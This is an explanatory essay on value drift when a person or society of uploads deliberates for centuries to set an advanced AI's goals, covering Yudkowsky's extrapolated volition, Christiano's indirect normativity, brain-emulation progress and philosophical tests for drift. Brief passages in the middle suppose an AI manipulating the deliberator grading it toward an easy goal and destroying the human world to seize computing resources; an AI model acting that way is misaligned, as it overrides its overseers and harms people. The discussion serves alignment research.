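# Value drift in very long deliberation by one person or a group of uploads

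## What is value drift, and which plans depend on very long deliberation?

Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that they would not endorse by the standards they started with. It is a problem for several AI safety proposals in which people deliberate for a very long time before deciding what an advanced AI should aim at or what humanity should do with its future. The deliberators might be one person, copies of that person running on computers, or a whole society of such copies. Every version assumes that they will still care about the right things when they finish, which in some versions is centuries later.

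Suppose a team of engineers asks one careful person, Ruth, to spend a thousand years deciding what a good future is and then to give her answer. Ruth is a retired judge who loves her family, hates to see people or animals suffer, and thinks people should run their own lives. She changes her mind when she meets a good reason, and she distrusts any conclusion that flatters her. The thousand years are subjective, meaning that they are years as she experiences them. A computer that ran her mind a thousand times faster than a brain would get through them in one calendar year.

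A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake and the standards by which she judges and revises what she cares about. Ruth's distrust of flattery is as much a part of her values as her love of her family, and losing it could do more damage because it protects her other values. Values can drift suddenly or gradually. Drift caused by a particular input or influence is called value corruption. For example, a visitor with a manipulative argument might talk Ruth into a creed that she would have seen through on her first day. If her interest in other people faded over three hundred years with no particular event causing it, that would be drift without corruption.

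No human body lasts a thousand years, so Ruth would have to do the work as an upload, also called a brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of her brain detailed enough to think and act as she would. Engineers can save the upload's state as a snapshot and start her again from it later. A reset ends a run and starts her again from a snapshot, so Ruth loses whatever the run did to her mind, including anything good.

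### Four ways for Ruth to change her mind

Ruth will change her mind over a thousand years, and the team hopes she will, since otherwise there would be little point in asking her to think. Some changes will give her better means to the same ends. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should be for, gives the example of someone who wants a banana and plans to reach it with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, the person would still want the banana but would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough to reach it.

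Other changes come from new facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Similarly, Ruth might learn in year 40 that some animal she had ignored can feel pain. She would then want to protect it, though her concern about suffering would not have changed.

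Her ends may also change in a way that she would endorse. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but that is a rationalization, and his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's deeper wish does not include killing Steve, because Fred's own standards already condemn the motive.

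Finally, Ruth's ends may change in a way that she would not endorse. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical pill that makes people think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. The pill is not harmless just because the murders will seem right once it takes effect. The article also mentions rotating spiral patterns that might change a person's mind without giving a reason, in effect hacking the brain. Only this kind of change is value drift. It can feel like learning to the person who undergoes it. Someone who has swallowed the pill sincerely approves of her new opinion, so the team cannot find out whether Ruth has drifted just by asking the Ruth of year 1000 if she is happy with her values.

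People disagree about where endorsed revision stops and drift begins. One simple test is to show the final answer to Ruth as she was on the first day and see whether she accepts it. Yudkowsky measures this gap by what he calls distance. At a short distance, people would readily agree with their extrapolated wish once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it became obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. If Ruth must agree immediately, much ordinary moral progress counts as drift. If she only has to agree after enough education, we need a way to distinguish education from the pill. Arbital draws the line using whatever conditions people would themselves endorse for telling valid arguments from arguments that merely change minds, but those conditions are part of a person's values and can drift too.

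*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the difficulty with a forager who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, and a modern computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life (a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules) could end up entirely dark. If enough schooling turned the forager into the computer scientist, it would be accurate to say either that he had found new objects for an old curiosity or that he had lost his original values. Defining drift by the starting standards gives authority to Ruth as she was on the first day, and anyone who thinks a wiser, later Ruth should have that authority will define drift differently.

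### Why anyone would hand over the question

The general approach is called indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses it as a function U(w), the utility of a possible world w. The person defining U cannot write it down directly, so he defines U(w) as how good he would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection, and he wants the AI to choose the action with the highest expected U. An idealization procedure is the specified way of improving someone's knowledge and reflection. Ruth's thousand years are one such procedure, and if her values drift, U changes with them.

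The usual argument for deliberating at length before giving a superintelligence fixed values starts with the Ancient Greeks. Arbital's article on extrapolated volition suggests that they would have told a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. People today have no obvious reason to think that their own best list of values would look better in a million years. Someone who wants a superintelligence to follow liberal democratic values can expect to want to adjust their definition after further discussion, so they should hesitate to make the first draft permanent.

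Yudkowsky also argues that a list of moral principles leaves out most human drives. Human psychology contains hundreds of them, which he represents loosely as a sum of components U1, U2, U3 and so on up to U245. A designer who gives an AI ten great moral principles transfers at best a rough version of U1 to U10. The AI then disregards the other 235 entirely, and people might end up perfectly safe but without any liberty. Ruth carries all her drives into the deliberation without anybody having to list them. This is an advantage, but it also makes drift dangerous in her case, because nobody has a written copy of her values to compare her with later.

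Another motive for delegating is time, since people who expect powerful AI soon may not have decades to spare for moral philosophy, while a hypothetical Ruth does. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, would allow delegation only in such an emergency, and compares it to building a city on the moon in order to work on global warming there. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* also objects to delegation, and proposes that neuroscientists work out the human decision procedure and then idealize it by its own criteria, without simulating people to do the work. This would spare everyone the boredom and loneliness of a real thousand years, but it would not avoid the dispute about endorsement, because somebody would still have to decide which revisions the procedure's own criteria allow.

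### Coherent extrapolated volition and the other plans

The best-known plan of this kind is the one Yudkowsky's essay is named after. He proposed that the first powerful AI should work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...", and act where those wishes agree. The AI would start from knowledge of actual people, perhaps complete readouts of their brains, and predict how they would develop. It would count only the desires that a person would want counted, which is a kind of filter against drift. It would also model people growing up among others, because Yudkowsky did not want the person one would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell". Ruth would be close to that if she worked alone. If the prediction became too uncertain or self-contradictory, the AI would have to wait, ask a programmer or shut itself down.

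Yudkowsky wanted distant future selves to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% probability that they will value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. People today should not fill their lives with cheesecake for that reason, but they might reasonably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same essay, he made these weighting rules something the process might choose instead of a requirement, because he wanted humanity to be able to replace the starting design easily. He thought extrapolation would bring out the good in human nature, but said he was not sure.

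Other plans rely more openly on somebody doing the thinking:

- The alignment researcher Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set an AI's goal by what an emulated human with enormous computing power would eventually decide, and did not consider the result an adequate solution.
- In the long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe and then takes a very long time to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible.
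- In a tree of short-lived copies, each copy of a person works briefly, passes parts of its question to further copies and stops.
- In a chain of question-and-answer intervals, or QACI, an AI works out what a person would have written in a fixed stretch of time if the question had been different, and each answer can supply the next question.

### How far brain emulation has come

As of late 2026, nobody can upload Ruth. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, will most likely make one up.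 An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. This difference is large over a thousand years of deliberation, because almost everything that happens to Ruth after the first few years will lie outside any record of her.

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals. In 2024 they finished mapping the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the research institute HHMI Janelia and others, and called it the largest brain map to date. Zanichelli and colleagues report a dense reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample at that resolution is also about a cubic millimetre,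 less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a brain. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains what researchers at Berkeley added to make the fly's diagram compute. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and firing threshold, because nobody can measure each cell, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does when a real fly touches something sweet. They tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held while others failed. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual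 insect that walked, groomed itself and fed. The article describes the demonstration as real science with limits, because engineers built part of what viewers saw and added it to the measured wiring. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, likewise found that the fly's reflexes still work with engineered actuators, but coordination requires substitute components.

The gaps matter for drift. A connectome does not record how strong a signal is at each contact, or how the contact changes as the animal learns. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes today's models as largely static, while real brains change constantly through learning, ageing and experience. A static upload of Ruth could not deliberate for a week. If the upload learned by slightly wrong rules, it might deliberate very well but drift in ways the living Ruth never would, and an observer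 could easily mistake the software's error for her considered opinion. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey, so even a good score on their measures would not show whether an upload kept its original's values.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, but it doesn't copy any particular person's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a contributor to the 2025 survey, cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and at least $7 billion, and suggests it might now take five years and $100 million. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse-grained model of the mouse brain feasible within five years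 and estimates ten years for a primate brain. Both the Asimov Press essay and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expect a human emulation to take decades. These forecasts come from people close to the work, and a coarse-grained model would fall far short of emulating a particular person.

How much this delay hurts depends on the plan. A society of uploads needs real uploads, and so does a tree of copies if the copies are meant to be of an actual person. The long reflection doesn't need uploads, because ordinary people could carry it out over many generations, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions emulations only as possible participants. Coherent extrapolated volition needs an AI that can predict people well, from a brain readout or an approximate model of a mind, but Yudkowsky does not require anybody to live through the extrapolation.

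Christiano's plan and QACI need only a mathematical definition of the deliberator. One participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that an AI can pursue whatever a certain program would output without running the program, provided that it can reason about the likely output. Another replies that the AI might have to run the program after all, and might use up the universe's resources doing it. The definition also needs data. One version in that discussion identifies the person by a brute-force search for a model that explains recordings of her brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge that non-invasive recordings such as fMRI lack the detail that emulation needs. The search could therefore settle on somebody who merely resembles Ruth. Even if it finds Ruth, she can drift as badly in a definition as she could running on a computer. If she loses her mind in year 600, her answer still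 becomes the AI's goal, because no engineer is there to notice and intervene.

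## Why does the outcome depend on the deliberator's values staying stable?

In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the outcome depends on one person's values staying stable because the AI's goal is whatever she eventually concludes, and nobody else can overrule her. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats or restrictions. Discussing the proposal with readers in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he said that you wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal lets people state their objections precisely.

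### One person and an unlimited computer

With Ruth as the person, the proposal has four steps:

1. The designers write down a mathematical description of Ruth's brain, H, which determines how she would respond to anything she saw or heard.
2. They define an ideal computer, T, with unlimited power. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, would be enough.
3. They define what would happen if H used T. Ruth could run programs of any size, including simulations of other people, and think for as long as she needed.
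4. When she finishes, the process outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

An AI can affect the output of a computation that nobody runs, because Ruth can use T to simulate the AI, or reason about what it does, and then choose a high number if it behaves as she wants. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says that this would let the people inside the computation control the AI in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. The designers therefore don't need to know in advance how to write down human values properly.

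The AI cannot calculate Ruth's grade, so it has to act on its best guess. Christiano argues that if it can reason as well as we can, it will know to avoid anything we suspect Ruth would mark down, such as torturing people. One participant doubts this and imagines a definition of H that contains only a cryptographic hash of Ruth's brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. We would still know that Ruth opposes torture, but the AI couldn't work it out from the definition. Christiano replies that the AI could use people's existing models of each other, or simply ask.

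Suppose that the AI predicts well, and that Ruth would lose her concern for suffering in year 600 of her thousand-year deliberation. The AI could predict that she will not mark it down for cruelty in the end, and could act on her drifted values from its first day. The length of the deliberation would therefore not give people time to notice the drift before it affected them.

### What Ruth has to do first

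A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked Christiano to imagine that a kidnapper had put him in a box for the rest of his life to answer a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might become resentful, develop a mental illness after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. The designers couldn't simply remove the parts of the brain that produce boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract him from the question or change his values, and if the simulation stopped as soon as he answered, he might think mainly about his impending death.

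Christiano answered that an unlimited computer makes the situation quite different from a box. He named two jobs that the person would probably do early on, while working out what should be done:

- create an extremely pleasant environment to work in
- create a community to work alongside, out of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people she reconstructs by simulating worlds like Earth.

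To address the concern about the box, he proposed giving the person comfort and company. He conceded that the process might change the person's values in other ways, and gave an example without a remedy. Ruth would soon realize that her situation was hypothetical, since nobody really has an infinitely powerful computer, and this might change how much she thinks people in hypothetical situations matter.

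His example is hard to classify. Ruth has learned a fact that bears on a moral question, which sounds like ordinary learning, but she also has a personal interest in the answer. Another participant suggests that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people may eventually notice this and direct the AI to benefit them instead of the biological humans who built it. That could happen without any drift. Stable values are necessary for the plan to work but not sufficient, because Ruth could favour herself even if her values never changed.

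Both of the early jobs can also change the person who does them. Participants worried that designing a whole environment from scratch might alter Ruth's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. An attractive simulated companion might be harmless at first but lead to wireheading, which means stimulating one's own sense of reward directly instead of doing anything worthwhile. Even without wireheading, she would have strong incentives to put off the main question indefinitely. Reconstructing people from simulated Earths also raises a moral problem, because a brute-force search through possible worlds would create some hellish ones. One participant argues that no moral person would do it. If Ruth does it anyway in year 3, her colleagues will exist only because she did something she would have refused to do in year 1.

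The most serious objection in the discussion is that Ruth has to create other people in her world and organize them into a productive society that does not drift, while preventing her own drift the whole time. The participant who raised this called it "far too hard for one person". This is unproven, but the plan does seem to need its safeguards before Ruth has had time to build them. A good community might keep her values steady, perhaps by letting her copies vote on important decisions, but she needs steady values to build that community.

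The AI whose goal Ruth is choosing could also influence her. If she simulates it closely to grade it, it could lead her to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. One participant suggests reversing the usual idea of keeping an AI in a box. The deliberators would stay in the box, take no input and never run the outside AI. But they cannot grade the AI in detail without studying it, so at some point they have to decide that they are powerful enough to let it in safely. If Ruth had become overconfident by then, she would make that decision too early.

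### Why errors of value are harder to correct

Suppose that in year 40 Ruth wrongly concludes that octopuses feel no pain, and builds a long argument on it. Factual mistakes like this tend to produce surprises, because sooner or later an experiment gives a result she didn't expect or a colleague with the same evidence reaches a different answer. Ruth wants to know the truth about octopuses, so she has a motive to find out what went wrong.

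If she instead knows that octopuses feel pain but has stopped caring, no experiment will expose the error, because her predictions about octopuses are as good as ever. She would have to notice it herself, after her values have changed. If she rereads her notes from year 1, she will see that she used to care, but she may put that down to sentimentality.

Partial drift is less hopeless. If Ruth still distrusts conclusions that flatter her, she might ask why she lost interest in octopuses just when protecting them became inconvenient. She can use her remaining standards to repair the damage to her other values. A change in the standards is worse, because it removes the means of repair and makes further changes more likely.

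Errors of fact can also be permanent. Ruth might run a program that never finishes, and then the process would never output a number. Christiano suggests stopping any program after, say, a million years of running time, but he also wants Ruth to be able to run arbitrarily large computations eventually, so no fixed limit can protect her forever. Still, Ruth would never want to hang the computer, so every version of her that understands the danger will cooperate with a precaution against it. If her values have drifted, she has no such reason to cooperate with a precaution against drift.

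Small errors of value may also have large effects. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay that criticizes Christiano's proposal, compares the search for the right utility function U to a walk across a landscape in which U is the highest peak. Ruth might stop on a lower hill. The peak might instead draw almost everybody on from the lower hills, given enough time, but the essay considers this too uncertain to bet the future on. If Ruth settles on U′, a reasonable approximation of U, then an AI that pursues U′ as hard as it can may produce a very different world. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimizes for it. A Ruth who had lost only her concern for animals would answer most everyday questions as before, but an AI that satisfied her in the most efficient way would have no reason to spare an animal.

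### Why early decisions matter most

Ruth makes her later decisions with the tools, institutions and colleagues she chose earlier. Suppose that in year 1 she slightly prefers to emulate people who enjoy agreeing with her. In year 5 these people help her write the rules for settling disputes. By year 20 the rules determine which researchers get computing time, and by year 100 those researchers are choosing and training their successors. The society now discourages disagreement, though nobody argued for that. If the same slight preference first appeared in year 900, it would affect only the last century's work, and Ruth would have colleagues who might object. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* describes the system as possibly chaotic, since her first decisions about the environment affect the next ones, and so on.

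She also has the least help with the early steps. She is alone, she has no experience of unlimited power and nobody has tested her tools. But her values have had little time to drift, so if she must rely on her own judgment for some irreversible decision, she may do better to make it in year 1, even though she knows less then.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that before Ruth does anything, the designers have to choose which features of her body to include. They might leave hunger out, because a hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly. But the capacity to be hungry may be part of what lets people sympathize with others who suffer, so they might include it and prevent her from deciding anything while hungry. Each such choice is a moral decision that looks like a technical one, and hundreds of years of deliberation could magnify its effects. The essay objects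 that the proposal replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has strong intuitions.

### How small risks add up

Suppose Ruth's deliberation has n steps, and each step has the same independent probability p of permanently corrupting her values. The probability that she completes all n steps with her values intact is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. This model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often an upload's values change.

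If p, the risk of lasting corruption at each step, is 0.1%, Ruth has about a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps, or one per year, without lasting corruption. With 10,000 steps, or one about every five weeks, her chance falls to 0.0045%. To have a 99% chance over 10,000 steps, she needs a risk of about one in a million per step, which is a thousand times lower than 0.1%.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that may well be false. One is that everybody faces the same risk. Suppose half of all candidates are immune and the other half face a risk of 0.2% per step. The average risk on the first step is still 0.1%, but a randomly chosen candidate now has about a 50% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, because the immune half always do. In that case, choosing the right person would matter far more than shortening the work.

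The other assumption is that corruption lasts. Suppose that a corrupted Ruth has a 1% chance per step of recovering. In the long run she will spend about 9% of her time corrupted, or about 1% if her chance of recovery is 10%. The total number of steps then matters much less than whether she is corrupted when she gives her answer. But while corrupted she might appoint successors or edit her own brain, and the effects of those decisions could last after she recovers.

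### Do a reflective person's values return to a centre?

Values may also drift through many small changes, with no single moment of corruption. If each step moves Ruth's values in a random direction along some scale, typically by 1 unit, and nothing pulls them back, they follow a random walk. Their typical distance from the start, as measured by the standard deviation, is √n units after n steps, or 100 units after 10,000 steps.

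In the alternative model, something pulls her back towards a centre. At each step she keeps 99% of her deviation and then receives a new random push. The standard deviation levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 7, however long she continues.

| Steps | Random walk | Pull towards a centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.1 |

A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* suggests that under ideal conditions people could test how such a process behaves and make sure that it passes basic sanity checks. A short trial might show that Ruth goes mad in a month. But because the two models are almost indistinguishable over ten steps, it would show very little about which column of the table describes her, and so about how far she will have drifted after a thousand years.

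A reflective person probably has some tendency to return to her earlier views. Ruth has a temperament and old loyalties, she rereads what she wrote, and she notices when a new opinion conflicts with the rest of what she believes. But reflection also resembles a random walk in that, when a good argument persuades her, she starts from her new opinion the next time she thinks about the subject and feels no duty to return to the old one.

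A pull that worked on every change would also ruin the plan. If Ruth lost 1% of every deviation at each step, half of any moral improvement would disappear within about 70 steps. The team wants her to keep the changes she would endorse and lose the others, so her own standards have to determine which changes are pulled back. I therefore expect the centred model to fit many of her particular opinions reasonably well as long as her standards stay stable. It fits her standards much less well, because she has nothing else that reliably pulls them back.

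Even slow movement of the centre is enough to spoil the result. If the centre takes its own random steps, a tenth the size of the steps her opinions take, the standard deviation of its position after 10,000 steps is 10 units, which is more than the 7 units by which her opinions vary around it. A constant push of a tenth of a unit per step in one direction also shifts her average position, eventually by 10 units in the centred model and by 1,000 units after 10,000 steps of the random walk. A taste for being agreed with could easily create such a push.

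Even if the deliberator's values become stable, that doesn't show they are the right ones, since someone who has joined a closed-minded creed can also be extremely stable. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers it plausible that the simulated person's moral philosophy would become stable in the long run, though this might depend on details such as whether her environment periodically puts her under stress.

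### Settle value questions now, or leave them to wiser successors?

Because values may drift, people disagree about how much to decide before handing value questions over to simulated successors. Supporters of leaving these questions to them argue that the successors will have more time, better tools and fewer emergencies, and can anticipate anything we can. If a critic today predicts that the deliberators' social life will turn toxic, the deliberators can read the prediction, isolate part of their society and examine it from outside. On this view, naming a danger does much to remove it, at least when the deliberators could fix the problem once they noticed it.

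The case for settling these questions now is that the successors may notice a danger only after they have altered themselves. They may also miss dangers that would have occurred to somebody else. Including many more people would help with that, but it would also give social pressure more opportunities to distort the result. People today also understand the pressures on themselves better than the pressures on an upload in year 600. And they agree with their own present values more than with those of a hypothetical descendant, though this is a weaker reason than it sounds, because people whose values have drifted agree with their own values too.

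Defenders of delegation have a good reply when they ask why the present is a better time to decide. If it is because people today have healthy surroundings and have not tampered with their minds, then designers should try to preserve those conditions for the successors. That would be worth more than any particular conclusion we could send them. I think this is right, but it makes stability a requirement of delegation without providing a method for achieving it.

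Complete delegation carries a risk even if the successors stay sane. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* describes a version in which the AI's only task is to hand control to an emulated research team once the team has worked for a fixed number of computing cycles. The designers would not need to understand much about human values, but the AI would have no moral guidance until the team finished, and might destroy the rest of the human world while securing the resources to run the simulation. People would still have to settle enough about values to prevent that.

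A middle position is that people today should work out a core set of considerations and warnings and leave the rest to their successors. The same participant argues against overengineering the starting conditions, since the deliberators exist to do basic philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do. He would concentrate on safeguards that encourage good research. By the arithmetic above, such preparation could be very valuable if it shortened the work. Cutting 10,000 steps to 1,000 raises the chance of avoiding lasting corruption from 0.0045% to 37%, if the remaining steps are no riskier. The first priority is to protect Ruth's standards, for example by deciding which changes she may make to her own mind in the first year. A final list of what is good can wait, because people would probably include their present mistakes in it.

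## How can drift be told apart from learning?

Nobody has found a test that separates value drift from learning in every case. Several tests work on easy examples, such as a pill that makes people approve of murder, but they give wrong or conflicting results when values change through reading, argument or experience. Most of the changes in Ruth's thousand years would come from these sources, so the engineers need some idea of which changes to protect her from.

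### Five tests on one novel

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a hard case in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves, yet it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist too. She could regard the book as brainwashing, or as showing her a more compelling way to live. She would take the second view after reading it, but knowing that doesn't tell her which view is right.

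Suppose Ruth is an altruist in year 1, then reads the novel in year 200 and becomes an egoist. If the Ruth of year 1 has to accept the result for the change to count as learning, this change is drift. But if Ruth had started as an egoist and another, equally honest novel had taught her to care about strangers, the Ruth of year 1 would have rejected that result too, and requiring her approval would have kept her selfish.

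The engineers might ask Ruth in advance which kinds of influence she accepts, without telling her where each one leads. Her answer would depend on how they describe the influence. She has never avoided books, so she would probably accept "a good novel with no false statements in it", but she would refuse "a text that turns altruists into egoists", even though both descriptions are true of the same book. The engineers could let her read it before she decides, but she would then be deciding as an egoist.

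Asking the later Ruth is no better, because she would approve of the novel and would have approved of the pill too. There is still a respectable argument for listening to later selves about how good their own lives are. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosophy paper on measuring a person's good when her preferences are unstable, concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for you. The relevant feelings are the ones you have while leading it. By that standard, the year-1 Ruth's disgust at an egoist's life doesn't make that life any worse for the Ruth who enjoys it. But the engineers asked Ruth what a good future is for everyone, not which life would suit her, and she could be content with her own life and still give a terrible answer.

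If both selves must approve a change, the engineers can rule out the novel as well as the pill. But the later self approves so easily that the result depends almost entirely on the earlier self's judgment, including its faults. If Ruth began with a cruel value, she could never lose it unless she already had some standard that condemned it. The rule suits engineers who trust the person they started with and fear corruption more than stagnation.

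Carlsmith discusses another test, for which he thanks the researcher Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against it. A fiery speaker who could convince Ruth of anything fails this test, as does a pattern of pixels that could give her any belief. The novel passes, because its effect depends on its content. Some ordinary attachments also fail, since people love the town they grew up in but would have loved another town just as much if they had grown up there.

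The last test is whether many routes lead to the same end point. Reflection is path-dependent if the same experiences and arguments lead to different end points when their order changes. This often happens in real life. In Carlsmith's example, you get to know Suzy, a future medical resident who likes Stoicism and cryptocurrency, and you follow her to Delaware, take up Seneca and make libertarian friends. Ruth's egoism looks like an accident of reading order if she becomes an egoist only when she reads the novel before some particular work of philosophy. It looks more like a conclusion she was always disposed to reach if she becomes an egoist whatever the order, even when she never reads the novel.

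But agreement between routes can also come from a weakness that all the versions share. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss, and whose users regularly come to see time spent in it as the highest good because it gives their brains such a strong reward signal. It might convert Ruth in year 5 or year 500, whatever she had read beforehand. He also raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of a person who keeps learning for long enough.

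None of the five tests distinguishes the novel that makes egoists from the novel that makes altruists, if both work in the same way and are equally hard to avoid. Anyone who thinks the first corrupts its readers and the second improves them is assuming that altruism is better, and the engineers had hoped to leave that sort of question to Ruth.

### Humans have no separate store of values

Carlsmith explains the difficulty by comparing people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximizes paperclips. Clippy's programmers wrote its goal in a slot in its architecture. They could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and intelligent, then read the slot to check that its goal is still the same. People have no such slot; their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so nobody can improve one part while holding "the values" fixed.

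He criticizes a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which he had treated as roughly his best guess about ethics. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure. The view explains how people can be wrong about what they value. In one of his examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives, and if he imagined those lives vividly, he would want to donate it. So buying the piano would be a mistake by his own standards.

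We can judge whether a watch is accurate because the time doesn't depend on the watch. The philosopher David Enoch pointed out that if your watch's reading determined the time, you would have no reason to charge the battery, since any reading would be correct. Similarly, if the outcome of Ruth's reflection determines what is valuable for her, we have no independent fact about her values to use in judging which kind of reflection is accurate.

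One possible test that doesn't depend on anybody's opinions is to give her all the facts. Carlsmith doubts that a person could take them in and remain recognizable. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. When asked whether the machines are conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is "no", and he warns that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. The present Joe would become galaxy Joe by learning enough, but it's unclear why that should make galaxy Joe's judgment decisive. Enough added knowledge and brainpower would also turn a dog into a godlike being, but its owner wouldn't consult that being about whether to have the dog put down.

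Facts also don't settle conflicts between ends. If Ruth can't work out from what she knows now how much weight her family should get relative to strangers, she may not be able to with complete knowledge either.

### Would a fully informed Ruth still be Ruth?

In the 1990s, philosophers debated earlier versions of galaxy Joe when they argued about the theory that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls the fully informed self an Ideal Advisor and traces the idea from Sidgwick to Rawls, Brandt and Railton. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable.

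Sobel starts from the fact that some experiences teach things no description conveys. To compare the life of a nun with the life of a soldier, the adviser apparently has to live both. If she lives them one after the other, the first life changes how she experiences the second. An adviser who goes to war after fifty years in a convent doesn't learn what war is like for an ordinary soldier.

Sobel therefore considers a version in which the adviser forgets each life after living it, so that earlier lives don't affect how she experiences later ones. But the nun's judgement of the two lives may differ from the soldier's, and the account then needs a way to combine them. If the adviser got all her memories back at the end, she would need a standpoint from which to weigh those judgements, and she couldn't get one from any of the lives. Sobel also suggests that she might go mad, or find ordinary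 people so pathetic that she would wish them dead.

With uploads, engineers could carry out the forgetting literally. They could start two copies of Ruth from the same snapshot, one on an altruist's life and the other on an egoist's, and ask each about the novel. The copies would give clear and opposite answers.

Defenders of full information can reply that an adviser could know everything about a life without adopting the outlook of the person living it. They can also reply that Sobel demands too much precision. If some informed versions of you recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This second reply is reasonable for a theory of well-being, but it doesn't help much when an AI needs one answer. Sobel's deeper complaint, as Murphy (1999) reports it, is that the limits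 removed by idealization help make us capable of valuing things as we do. Perhaps Ruth treasures an afternoon with her sister partly because she won't have many more. An adviser with unlimited afternoons might know this about her without sharing the feeling.

Rosati asks whether the adviser is still the same evaluator. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, sets out two arguments. In the first, a man freely points out his friends' faults, and his adviser needs empathy to understand how they feel. If the man himself has none, he may not care what the adviser wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would. The second argument is that the adviser may be impossible. A person choosing between a sympathetic life and a resolutely obtuse one is also choosing which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress, unlike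 someone choosing between peach and licorice ice cream, whose tastes stay the same. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would adapt so completely to each that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. He adds that her arguments work only against an adviser who knows everything there is to know, and that she might accept one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Similarly, Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself that has unlimited time and can go anywhere, but is not much smarter than he is and can't modify itself. He trusts it more because it is so ordinary. This is a reason to give Ruth a thousand years with her own brain instead of an enlarged one, although her own brain can drift too.

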